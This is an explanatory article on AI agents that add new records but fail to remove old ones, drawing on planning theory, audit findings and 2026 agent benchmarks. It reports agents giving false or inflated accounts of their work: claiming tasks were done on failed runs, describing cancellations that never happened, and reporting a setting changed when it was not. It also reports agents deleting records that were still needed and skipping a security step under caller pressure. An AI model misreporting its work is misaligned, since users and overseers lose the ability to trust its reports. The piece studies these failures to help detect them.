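# Half-finished state transitions: when AI agents add the new record and leave the old one in place

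## What a half-finished change is

Many business changes require something new to start and something old to end. A change is half-finished when the new part takes effect but at least one of the required endings never happens. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out in other software, make this mistake by adding the new record and leaving the old one in place. They often report the job as done anyway.

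Suppose that Dana works in accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers, and is moving to purchasing, the team that orders from them. Her manager asks an agent to make the move in the company's systems. The agent must:

- grant Dana the purchasing role, which lets her raise purchase orders;
- give her 12 open invoices to Lee, who stays in accounts payable;
- revoke her payment-approver role;
- take her off the approval queue, the list from which the payment software picks an approver.

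Granting the purchasing role is an additive step, meaning one that creates, grants, assigns or activates something. Revoking the approver role and removing Dana from the queue are subtractive steps, which end, revoke, cancel, close or delete something that the change replaces. Reassigning the invoices is both additive and subtractive, because each invoice in this company's software has a single owner field, and writing Lee's name there erases Dana's. A person can hold any number of roles, however, so granting a new one leaves the old one in place.

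Depending on which halves take effect, Dana's move can come out in four ways.

| | Old access ended | Old access still in force |
|---|---|---|
| **New access in force** | Complete: Dana can raise orders and cannot approve payments | Half-finished: Dana can raise an order and approve its payment |
| **New access not in force** | Dana can do neither job and asks for help the same morning | Nothing has changed, and Dana cannot start work in purchasing |

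If Dana's new access is missing, the problem surfaces quickly because she can't raise an order. If she has both the old role and the new one, she sees no error. She can do her new job, Lee has the invoices, and her manager sees a finished transfer. Yet the company has lost its separation of duties, the rule that one person should not control both ordering and payment. Dana could now order from a firm she owns and approve the invoice. Even if she is honest, a thief with her password would have the same access, and a second person would no longer check her orders for mistakes.

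The agent may also finish only part of the removal. If it revokes Dana's approver role but forgets to clear the queue, payments still go to her even though she can no longer approve them, and after a few days a supplier complains. If it clears the queue but forgets to revoke the role, Dana stops receiving requests and everything looks right, but she can still approve any payment she opens. This second error is harder to find because the agent has removed the only visible sign of it.

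### How an agent acts on business software

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, which are functions with names and arguments, and writes a program that runs the tools the model calls. To give Dana the purchasing role, the model might write `grant_role(user="dana", role="purchasing")`. The program passes this tool call to the company's access-management system, receives a result such as "success", and adds it to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents that work by typed commands, uses this kind of loop. The agent issues one command, the environment executes it and returns the outcome, and the run continues until the agent declares itself done or reaches a step limit. The trace is the log of messages, tool calls, arguments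 and results.

Each result in a trace covers one call, so an accurate "success" after the grant gives no information about the approver role. The agent also decides when to stop, so if it never attempts a removal, the trace has no failed call to show for it.

Inside one database, programmers can group several changes into a transaction, which the database applies in full or not at all. Dana's move probably doesn't fit inside one, because her roles may be in the access-management system, the invoices in an accounting package and the queue in a workflow tool, perhaps from three different vendors. Each is the system of record for its own entries, meaning the business treats those entries as the truth, and each saves its change as soon as the call succeeds. If the agent stops halfway, the changes it has already made remain. Engineers can handle this with a saga, which splits a long operation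 into separately committed steps and gives each one an action that can undo it.

However, all-or-nothing mechanisms protect only the steps that someone includes in them, even when a single database holds everything. A transaction that included the grant and the invoice transfers but not the revocation would commit successfully and leave Dana with both roles.

### Add lists and delete lists

Automated planning research has had exact terms for the two halves of a change since 1970. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot that has to find its way around and rearrange objects. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as ATR(a) for "the robot is at place a". It describes each action, or operator, by a name with parameters, a precondition that must hold before the action applies, and two lists of effects. The add list contains the statements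 that become true, and the delete list contains those that the program can no longer guarantee. For goto(a, y), which moves the robot from a to y, the add list contains ATR(y) and the delete list contains ATR(a).

If S is the set of statements that hold beforehand, A the add list and D the delete list, then in simplified form the new state is

S′ = (S − D) ∪ A.

The new state is the old state with everything on the delete list removed and then everything on the add list added. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research frequently represented actions this way for many years.

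Dana's move has 13 entries on its add list: the purchasing role and Lee's ownership of each of the 12 invoices. Its delete list has 14: the approver role, the queue entry, and Dana's ownership of the same 12 invoices. Replacing Dana with Lee in each invoice's owner field also removes Dana's ownership, which covers 12 of the deletions. The agent has to delete the approver role and the queue entry separately.

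The robot's goto operator has both an add list and a delete list, so a planner that uses it cannot leave the robot in two places at once. Business software often splits these lists between separate tools. The tool that grants a role has an empty delete list, and the tool that revokes a role has an empty add list. Neither tool refers to the other, so the agent has to link them.

Nilsson and Fikes also had to decide what happens to statements that an action doesn't affect. Green's earlier problem solver needed a special axiom for every such relation, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. Planning researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Their solution in STRIPS was to name only the relations that an operator affects and assume that the rest still hold. Business databases behave in much the same way, so an old record stays in place until something explicitly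 removes it.

STRIPS tied each derived statement to the basic ones it was derived from. For example, the robot's program might derive from the positions of two boxes that they stand next to each other, and moving a box would then also invalidate "next to". A payment system could similarly compute its approval queue from the list of people who hold the approver role, so that revoking someone's role would also remove them from the queue. In Dana's company the queue is a separate list, and her name stays on it until someone removes it. Nobody can tell from the request "move Dana to purchasing" which arrangement a company has.

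A planner uses the two lists to predict what an action will do. We can also use them to test an agent's end state, which is what the records say once the agent has stopped acting. Each entry on the add list gives a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the end state, such as "Dana holds the purchasing role." Each entry on the delete list gives a negative postcondition, a statement that something must no longer exist or be in force, such as "Dana does not hold the payment-approver role." Frame conditions state what the change must leave untouched. Dana keeps her e-mail account, the other approvers stay on the queue, and the invoices Lee already had remain with Lee. A company with a live agent cannot assume that its frame conditions hold, as STRIPS could, because the agent might alter anything its tools can reach.

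A change is half-finished when, in the end state, every statement in A is true and at least one statement in D is still true.

### Failures that resemble it

A crash that raises an error can leave the same records. Suppose the agent grants the purchasing role and transfers the invoices, and then the call to revoke the approver role times out. Dana again ends up with both roles, but the trace contains an error, and a program can catch it and then retry the call or alert a person. If the agent never tries to revoke the role, every call in the trace succeeds, so no error triggers a retry or an alert.

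In a change to the wrong record, the agent does remove an approver role, but from a different employee who is also called Dana. A reviewer who only counts the calls will find the right number of each kind. A reviewer who checks the records will find two faults, because the first Dana still has her approver role and the second has lost one she needs.

Deleting too much is the opposite error. An agent that empties the whole approval queue to remove Dana's name meets the negative postcondition that she is no longer in the queue, but leaves the company with nobody to approve payments. Only a frame condition catches this. A developer who responds to missed removals by telling the agent to clean up more thoroughly may cause this error. The deletion rule in STRIPS could also remove statements unnecessarily, which Nilsson and Fikes accepted in return for a consistent model of the world. Needless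 deletions do far more harm when they remove live accounts instead of statements in a model.

Lai and colleagues make similar distinctions between leaving stale records untouched, updating the wrong entity and stopping too early. They rate replacing a wrong record as the hardest kind of task across the seven models they tested.

### Half-finished changes before AI

People leave changes half-finished too. *An Introduction to Computer Security* (Guttman and Roback, 1995), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes employees who move to a new position and keep the access rights of their old one. It calls this "authorization creep" and objects that it conflicts with the principle of least privilege, under which people hold only the access their work requires. The description also suggests why this happens. Each change of position sets off the process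 for granting access, and the new job can hardly start without it, but somebody has to remember to remove the old access as a separate step.

NIST's current guidance, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers Dana's situation in a control called Personnel Transfer. The organisation must review whether a transferred employee still needs their existing access, modify it to suit the new post, and notify the people responsible, within time limits that the organisation sets. In several of the control's examples, old access is removed and new access is added, as when the employee hands back old keys and receives new ones, or administrators close old accounts and open new ones. Another example is a transferred employee who still needs official records from the previous post, which the organisation should provide for. Somebody therefore has to decide which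 of the person's old access goes on the delete list, and an agent that hasn't been given that decision can only guess.

The problem persists despite guidance. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security audited Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, between October 2024 and December 2025. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 17% of employees who had transferred within CBP kept access they no longer needed. CBP also failed to promptly disable 20% of the sampled accounts of employees who had left. Its access-management system did not cover all of its applications, so nobody could see all of a person's access rights in one place. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that CBP blamed human error and an inability to track changes in access over time. HSToday's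 *DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access to Systems and Information* summarises the inspector general's similar findings on transfers and departures at the citizenship, emergency-management and immigration-enforcement agencies. The 17% figure measures how often old access remains after a transfer at one agency, not how often anyone misuses it.

Leftovers like these can be harmless for years until a later change activates them. One sat unused for nine years at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, and then cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg, but left its code in the program that routed orders to the market. In 2005 it moved the code that counted executed shares, which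 Power Peg had used to determine when to stop, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. Knight intended to delete the old code, and the new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.

During the rollout, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so the old code stayed in place and neither half of the change was made there. The change was half-finished in the system as a whole, because orders now carried the flag in its new meaning while one server still acted on the old one. Seven servers processed the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working count and kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight turned 212 customer orders into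 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings. The charges concerned its missing safeguards rather than the leftover code itself. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not review them. A second technician did not check the eight servers after the rollout because Knight had no written procedure that required it.

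## What recorded agent runs show

Researchers have recorded many thousands of agent runs in which the agent had to remove or end something old. Few studies counted missed removals separately, so estimates of the size of the problem depend on what each study counted.

### Replacing a stale record

Most tests of AI agents start from clean records, so the agent has nothing old to remove. Lai and colleagues designed ClawForge to start from to-do lists, calendars, inboxes and files seeded with items that were half done, out of date or contradictory. They ran seven models on 362 tasks, with a limit of 25 commands per task. A program checked the final state of the records, so an agent could take any steps that left them correct.

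One task concerns preparations for a release in Seattle. The user tells the agent that something "was staged wrong" and asks it to check whether the next step is stale, replace it with the correct version, and leave the next step and the meeting correctly set. The task board holds a low-priority item called "Existing Seattle release follow-up", which is the stale one. The correct item and the calendar entry for the meeting don't exist yet. Six commands solve the task:

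1. List the pending tasks.
2. List the calendar entries.
3. Check today's calendar in Los Angeles time.
4. Mark "Existing Seattle release follow-up" as complete.
5. Add a high-priority task, "Seattle release replacement next step".
6. Add the meeting, "Seattle replacement release sync".

Only the fourth command removes anything. An agent that skips it leaves two next steps on the board for the same release, and a colleague has to guess which one is current. The request is more explicit than "move Dana to purchasing" because it mentions a stale item and asks for its replacement, so the agent doesn't have to infer that something must be removed.

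The models still did badly on tasks of this kind, which Lai and colleagues call wrong-state replacement. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 17% of them, GPT-5.4 13%, o3 7% and Claude Opus 4.6 2%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 passed none. The best result is "below 17%" in the paper's abstract but 17.4% in its discussion. The higher figure is probably right, because the task numbers suggest there are 46 such tasks, and eight passes out of 46 is 17.4%. If there are 46 tasks, the seven models together passed about 18 of 322 runs.

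These percentages are strict passes, so a run counts as successful only if it passes every required check. Lai and colleagues also gave partial credit, a weighted average of the checks on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares both scores on two kinds of task. State repair consists of the replacement tasks and a similar set. In the other kind, the agent must recognise existing work and not create it again.

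| Model | State repair, strict pass | State repair, partial credit | Avoiding duplicates, strict pass | Avoiding duplicates, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.7% | 0.68 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.3% | 0.50 | 95% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.1% | 0.59 | 95% | 0.99 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.5% | 0.43 | 95% | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.4% | 0.41 | 100% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 13.0% | 0.68 | 95% | 0.99 |
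| GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.62 | 100% | 1.00 |

GPT-5.4 left existing records alone every time it should have, but it fully repaired a wrong record in only 12% of tasks. It still earned 62% of the available credit for repairs, so many of its failed attempts must have come close. Averaging the checks would therefore make the model look moderately competent at repairs, even though it rarely completed one.

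Agents don't always check what already exists before they act, despite the near-perfect scores for avoiding duplicates. In another group of tasks, the agent had to resume interrupted work and add only what was missing. Strict pass rates on these tasks ranged from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. The weaker models tended to create duplicates because they didn't inspect the board and calendar first.

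In some failed replacements, the agent created the new item and left the stale one in place, while in others it retired the stale item and stopped before creating the new one. Lai and colleagues don't say how many runs fell into each group, so the failure rate of 83% or more can't be read as the rate of missed removals. They also ran each model only once and report no confidence intervals. The difference between 13% and 17% may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between state repair and duplicate avoidance is far too wide for that.

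### Corrections that stop partway

A stale task is easy to see on a short list, but in longer work an old decision may survive in one file after the agent has recorded the new one in another. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11 professional projects that they reconstructed from real material with 13 experts. The projects range from a company audit to a home design and contain 150 subtasks. Seven agent systems worked through them, each keeping its own files throughout. About 64% of the 661 input files arrived after a project had begun, so the agents often had to revise earlier work.

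In the home-design project, the client decided to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, recorded the new requirement, but its final decision register, the list of decisions in force, still listed keeping the dressing table as the current direction and included the follow-up actions for that decision. A designer working from the register would have kept planning for the dressing table.

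An agent running on GLM 5.2 made a similar error in a financial project. Feedback corrected a payment due in 2026 from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent entered the correct amount in a note of changes but left the old amount in the working schedule of capital spending, where the spreadsheet continued to use it. Anyone who read the note would think the agent had dealt with the correction, but every calculation based on the schedule included an extra 5.9 million yuan.

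Gemini 3.8 Flash left missing calibration data listed as the current obstacle in a task register, although it wrote in its closing memo that the data had arrived. In an audit, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its summary that nobody had verified whether the list of items under test was complete, but it still claimed a complete sample in its detailed workpaper. In all four cases, the agent recorded the new information somewhere but left the old version in the place where people would use it.

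Liu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a problem and don't count how often it occurred. In the audit project, all seven systems responded directly to the reviewers' comments, but only four carried the changes through to the other affected files, and only one met the requirement for tracing them across files.

The overall scores are consistent with this. Every system scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on its final package than on its individual subtasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on its final package. But final packages had to meet extra requirements, such as being ready for the recipient to use, so leftovers account for an unknown part of the drop. An AI model marked the work, and in a check on three projects by one system, it agreed with experts on 93% of 478 decisions.

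Mostly Serious' *When AI Fixes the Summary but Leaves the System Wrong* describes a small commercial test in which GPT-5.4 ran 36 times in a simulated company with support tickets, billing records and work orders. The agent received early information, then more accurate information that should have led it to change certain fields. In 32 of the 36 runs, at least one record was still wrong at the end. The most common failures, 28 in all, were in billing and account-review fields. The agent often improved its summary without updating all the fields that the next employee would rely on.

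Mostly Serious also tested a general instruction to check and fix the fields that should change whenever new information arrived. All nine runs without the instruction failed, as did seven of the nine with it. This is weak evidence that the instruction helped. If it had no effect and two of the 18 runs were going to succeed anyway, both would be in the instructed group about one time in four. The main test covered only two business scenarios, so its 36 runs are repetitions of a few situations rather than a sample of office work. The firm also sells AI workflow design and testing, which gives it a reason to publish alarming results.

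### Removals reported but not made

An employee can discover a leftover by comparing two files, but a customer on the phone usually has only the agent's word. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents in the role of "Riley", who handles card problems for a fictional bank. Simulated callers took each agent through 100 scenarios three times, for a total of 3,300 calls. Each call had its own database, and Riley could look up a customer, find a card, change a card's status, request a replacement and update a delivery. An AI judge then compared each conversation with its trace.

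In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. The trace contained a single call to `request_card_replacement` and no cancellation. The earlier order still stood, though the customer would reasonably expect only one card. None of the five tools was described as cancelling replacement orders, so the agent may have had no direct way to cancel one. In that case, it should have told the customer.

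Meyer and colleagues reviewed the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed criteria and found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent said and what it did. These made up about 2% of the failed criteria and involved 10 of the 11 agents. In 14 of the mismatches, nothing in the trace supported the agent's claim. In four, a tool result contradicted it, and in nine, the agent announced something too early or misdescribed the existing state. The count covers false statements of every kind, not just false reports of removal. It is deliberately conservative because it includes only cases where the judge's explanation explicitly described the mismatch.

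The bank's rule for lost and stolen cards led to many more failures. Riley had to offer to freeze an active card before ordering a new one. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly. When an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, they handled 13 of 33 correctly. An agent that gives way can send out a new card while a thief can still use the old one. Because the callers were pressing the agents to skip the step, these calls don't measure how often agents forget it.

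The study relied on one AI judge, and no person checked a sample of its verdicts. Meyer and colleagues work for the company that runs the test platform, and six of the 11 voice agents used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that is now old. The results show that agents can report cancellations they haven't made, but a bank can't use these results to estimate how often a current agent would do so.

An agent can also attempt a removal, fail, and report success. *OfficePrism* (2026), a set of office tasks for agents, includes a request to turn off a user's automatic e-mail reply. The agent listed the user's two mail accounts, correctly chose the active one over an archived alias, and called the right tool, but it passed the word "False" as text instead of the true-or-false value that the setting required. The agent reported that it had turned the reply off, but the final database didn't contain the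 required value. A reviewer who looked only for a missing call would have missed this error, because finding it requires checking the stored value and its type.

### Errors that lean toward inaction

We can't tell from single cases whether agents generally do too little or make mistakes in every direction. The largest study of this question, *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026), comes from Toloka, a company that tests AI models. It compared 18 models on private tasks in seven settings, including an airline, a warehouse operation and a bank's personnel desk. The plan was for each model to do every task five times, and this produced 75,172 graded runs. An expert had written out the correct final database for each task, and a program compared the agent's result with it field by field. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning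 setting, got all five runs right on 52% of tasks.

For a large part of these runs, de la Gueronniere took the fields that require judgment, such as a ticket's priority or status, and checked whether wrong values overstated or understated a problem. Raising a priority unnecessarily overstates a problem, for instance, and leaving a problem without a flag understates it. The errors were understatements 65% of the time, and 74% of the time in fields meant to bring a problem to someone's attention. When an agent got a required customer notification wrong, it had failed to send it in 86% of cases. All 18 models understated problems more often than they overstated them, with understatements making up between 54% and 79% of their errors.

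Most of the omissions are steps that add something, such as raising an exception flag or notifying a customer, so the finding doesn't prove that agents skip removals. It fits a wider habit of leaving out follow-up work once the main action is complete. Missed removals may be part of that habit, but these figures don't include a separate rate for them.

The agents' own reports were almost useless for finding the errors. De la Gueronniere measured how often an agent's last message claimed that the task was done. For 16 of the 18 models, the rate differed by less than five percentage points between passed and failed runs. OpenAI's GPT models made the claim in about 12% of their failed runs, and nearly all the others did in 28% to 45%. The GPT models also claimed success less often when they had succeeded, so their lower figure doesn't make their reports more reliable. The agents took about as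 many turns on tasks they failed as on tasks they passed. More than 90% of the failures by GPT and Claude Opus models involved no crash, loop or other visible fault.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a much higher rate of false reports. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents wrongly signalled completion in 75.8% of their failures. This figure covers only agents designed to give an explicit completion signal, which AppWorld stores in a status field. Toloka looked for a claim of success in an ordinary closing message, and an agent can end a conversation without making one, so the two rates measure different behaviour. Both also include failures unrelated to removal, and some AppWorld agents claimed to have finished after reading records without changing any.

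Toloka warns that its answer key may be wrong on 187 tasks, where at least 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the expert's. Leaving those tasks out lowers the share of errors on the calm side from 65% to 62%, which hardly changes the conclusion, but it raises the leading models' pass rates by 12 to 14 percentage points.

The policy for the bank's personnel desk required the agent to close each ticket, a subtractive step, but only after the user acknowledged the solution. The simulated user didn't always reply, so some tickets in this data stayed open because the agent never got the chance to close them. Correcting for this flaw in the test added 7 to 11 points to the GPT models' scores and 1.7 points to Claude Opus 4.7's.

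A month later Toloka tested a stronger model, Anthropic's Fable 5. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that it solved 57.8% of the tasks in all five runs, up from 50.1% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Models still leaned toward inaction, which accounted for 63% of directional errors across the report's 28 models and 67% of Fable 5's. Fable 5 reliably solved 45% of the tasks that Opus 4.8 had sometimes solved, but only 7% of those that Opus 4.8 had always failed.

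Toloka concludes that better models alone won't fix the problem. One upgrade is weak evidence for that, and the company sells tests of the kind it recommends. The results do show that a model's overall score can rise by nearly eight points while most of its remaining judgment errors still come from doing too little.

### Models of late 2026

Two studies from November 2026 include more recent models. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring removal by itself, although they worked with program code instead of business records. They found functions and fragments that programmers had deleted from 34 popular open-source Python projects, and put the old code back into the current version without changing the code that had replaced it. They kept the result as a task if it caused at least one test file that had passed before to fail. The agent started with the new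 code already in place and had to find and delete the old code.

The 200 tasks required an agent to delete 257 lines from 16 files on average. Yuan and colleagues measured deletion coverage, the share of the obsolete lines that the agent removed. If G is the set of obsolete lines and D the set of lines the agent deleted, then

coverage = |G ∩ D| / |G|.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven models, removed 76.2% of the obsolete lines on average but got every test working again in only 23% of tasks. The 60-minute time limit doesn't explain the shortfall, because the model submitted its work as finished in all 154 of its unsuccessful runs. Across all seven models, only 2.1% of the 1,201 unsuccessful runs contained no deletions. Agents usually began the removal but missed part of it.

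On 40 of the tasks, Yuan and colleagues then replaced the instruction to clean up obsolete code with a general request to repair the program, and left everything else the same. The table shows the effect on three models. The recovery score is the average share of failing test files that the agent got working again. A run scores zero if it broke a file that had worked before.

| Model | Coverage, asked to clean up | Coverage, asked only to repair | Recovery, asked to clean up | Recovery, asked only to repair |
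|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

When nobody asked for a cleanup, the agents repaired the program about as well as before but left most of the obsolete code. This is the clearest evidence so far that the wording of a request affects how much agents remove. "Move Dana to purchasing" resembles the repair request because it names the desired result and doesn't mention what has to end. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent that leaves harmless old code has arguably done what the user asked, whereas Dana's manager would not accept her keeping the power to approve payments.

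Some agents made the opposite mistake and deleted code that the program still needed. Agents broke a previously working test file in 115 runs, sometimes for this reason. Kimi K3 removed a required function, which broke the program, but the test it had written to confirm that the function was gone still passed. In a different task, DeepSeek's model instead kept an obsolete method for saving data and added a new method to support it, when it should have deleted the obsolete one.

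Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, also study deletion on its own, using requests to remove code from a single file. Their test distinguishes between agents that don't try to delete, agents that look in the wrong place, and agents that remove too much. The same distinction could be useful in studies of business records.

Leftovers can also accumulate in an agent's own instructions. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), one AI model, the builder, read a company's documents and built a customer-support agent from them. The company then changed its rules in five rounds, archiving old pages without providing a list of changes, and the builder had to update the agent each time. The builders included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and every support agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

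A few outdated rules did little harm. On one airline support ticket about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four outdated versions of a rule still passed all 14 attempts. But while agents that had every rule they needed resolved about seven in ten airline tickets, they resolved only about one in three once six or more outdated versions had built up. Rules that change often may also be harder to apply, so the outdated versions might not have caused the whole drop.

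The way the builder stored the rules is a better clue. Support agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones. The drop was 3 to 7 points when the builder had rewritten the rules as compact notes, diagrams or instructions, where it could overwrite the old version at each update.

The same study shows agents failing to undo their own changes. Some simulated customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message. Agents succeeded on 66% of tickets with straightforward customers, but on less than half that share with these customers. Devanathan and colleagues found that agents routinely acted on the first message, by changing a ticket, disabling an access key or paying out money, and then didn't reverse or revise the action after the correction. They tested each type of customer on different tickets, so part of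 the gap may come from the tickets. They also don't report how many of the failures involved an action that the agent should have reversed.

### Which figures isolate the missed removal

The percentages in these studies aren't interchangeable, because most count missed removals together with other errors, and the only one that measures removal alone is about code.

| Study | Result | What it measures |
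|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Best model removed 76.2% of obsolete lines | Removal itself, in program code |
| Lai and colleagues | No model passed more than 17.4% of replacement tasks | Missed removals together with missing replacements and other errors |
| Liu and colleagues | Old decisions and amounts still in use | Individual cases of missed removal, with no rate |
| Meyer and colleagues | At least 27 mismatches in 1,290 failed criteria | False statements of all kinds, including one false cancellation |
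| De la Gueronniere | 65% of directional errors on the calm side | Omissions of many kinds, most of them additive steps |
| Mostly Serious | 32 of 36 runs left a wrong record | Any field that the agent failed to correct |
| Devanathan and colleagues | Success roughly halved with six or more outdated rules | The effect of leftovers, not how often agents leave them |

None of these studies reports how often an agent working on business records makes every required addition but misses a required removal, either for the models of late 2026 or for earlier ones. Lai and colleagues may already have the data to calculate this rate for the seven models they tested, because their program checks separately whether the agent retired the stale item and whether it created the new one.

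## Why agents skip the removal

No study examines missed removals on their own, so we have to infer their causes from experiments that changed the request, the tools or the scoring. Six explanations are plausible, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The request names only the new state | Agents remove the old record when someone asks them to |
| The agent has to look for the old record | Agents remove it when the request identifies it |
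| The agent is cautious or lacks permission | The trace shows a question, a refusal or an access error |
| The agent thinks the tool replaces the old value | Failures drop when the tool's description says that old values stay in force |
| Training or grading checked only the new record | Agents remove more after training that rewards removal |
| The model generally prefers adding | Agents add even when removing is just as easy and nothing is hidden |

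### Requests that name only the new state

Wording clearly matters in code, since agents left most of the obsolete lines in place when Yuan and colleagues asked only for a repair.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can finish a job and still break a requirement that the request left out. The benchmark has six incomplete versions of each of 48 fully specified tasks, with the goal, the context or a constraint missing or ambiguous. Five models ran every version in four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points.

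Revoking Dana's approver role resembles one of these constraints, because the visible job gets done without it. Inviting the agent to ask questions may not help much, since an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have rescued unfinished work but would not have prevented most constraint violations. But the comparison with Dana's role is loose, because the constraints covered what agents could touch and had to preserve, not what they had to end.

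*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that users don't state but that an agent can discover by looking around. For example, a user who asks an agent to clear out old documents because storage is running low still expects it to spare current work and anything that hasn't been backed up. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents miss unstated requirements in ordinary work.

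Wording can't be the whole explanation. In the Seattle request, Lai and colleagues asked for the stale item to be replaced, and the models still failed most tasks of that kind. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* reports failures even on a set of 200 code edits that required only deletion. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 12 models, failed about one edit in five, and the weakest failed 82%.

### Old records that the agent has to find

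An agent can create a record without knowing what already exists, but to end one it needs an identifier or some other way to find it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of agents in company workflows, describes a model that had to update an incident, INC_051. The model confused the identifier and the update failed, so it created a new incident instead. It then sent an e-mail, created a calendar event and updated a personnel case, all for the new incident, and left the original unchanged.

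If agents skip the removal because they have trouble finding the old item, telling them where it is should help. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol four increasingly detailed prompts. Neither an explicit instruction to delete nor a pointer to the right region of the file made much difference, but giving the model the exact lines almost eliminated incomplete deletions.

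Vaguer directions had mixed results. When Yuan and colleagues listed the files that contained obsolete code, deletion coverage rose by 15 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but fell by 3 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Agents also leave old items in place even when they find them. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* compared five models' code changes with those of human developers on 197 real software problems that all five models had solved. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines that developers deleted, and the right function, class or module for 68% to 74%, but they deleted only 45% to 52% of those lines. Failure to find the right place therefore explains only part of the missed deletions, though some of the models' changes may be valid alternatives to the developers' solutions.

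In *SWE-Residual* (2026), coding agents took over work that another agent had started. They inspected the earlier changes in every run, but tended to let those changes define what remained to be done, and left the errors and omissions in place. For three of the agents, runs that kept more of the inherited work than usual succeeded 14 to 23 percentage points less often. An agent therefore has to both find an old record and recognise that it is wrong or obsolete.

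The search becomes harder when other records repeat the old value. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, notes that replacing a fact rarely leads to a review of the summaries and commitments derived from it. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks, includes one in which the agents receive an amendment partway through. OpenAI's Sol model received it in all eight attempts but updated every required record in only four. Gemini succeeded in seven attempts, and Opus and Grok in all eight, so this difficulty varies widely between models.

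### Caution and missing permission

A cautious agent would find Dana's approver role, then ask about it or decline to remove it. An agent without permission would try to revoke the role and get an error. Both cases would leave evidence in the trace, unlike a simple oversight.

Sometimes an agent can't remove the old record. Riley, the voice agent for the fictional bank, seems to have had no tool to cancel a replacement card, and some developers withhold deletion rights on purpose. But agents also leave things behind when they have every permission they need. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents root privileges, meaning full control of the machines they were repairing. It tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 infrastructure tasks, three times each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on the repair itself but only 38.9% of the checks for leftovers.

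All the leftover checks came from two tasks. One recreates an incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server's new identity didn't match its registry entry, which blocked users' requests for data. The strongest attempts restored access to the data but didn't clear the marker showing the incident as open. Only 1 of the 54 cleanup checks on this task passed. Clearing a marker destroys no data, so the agents probably didn't leave it out of caution. But Gao and colleagues don't quote the agents' instructions, so this may be another removal that nobody explicitly requested.

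In the other task, which involved a program that schedules computing jobs, the agents passed 188 of 432 checks for leftover packages and outdated settings. The 38.9% figure comes from only two tasks, so it can't serve as a general rate of failed cleanup.

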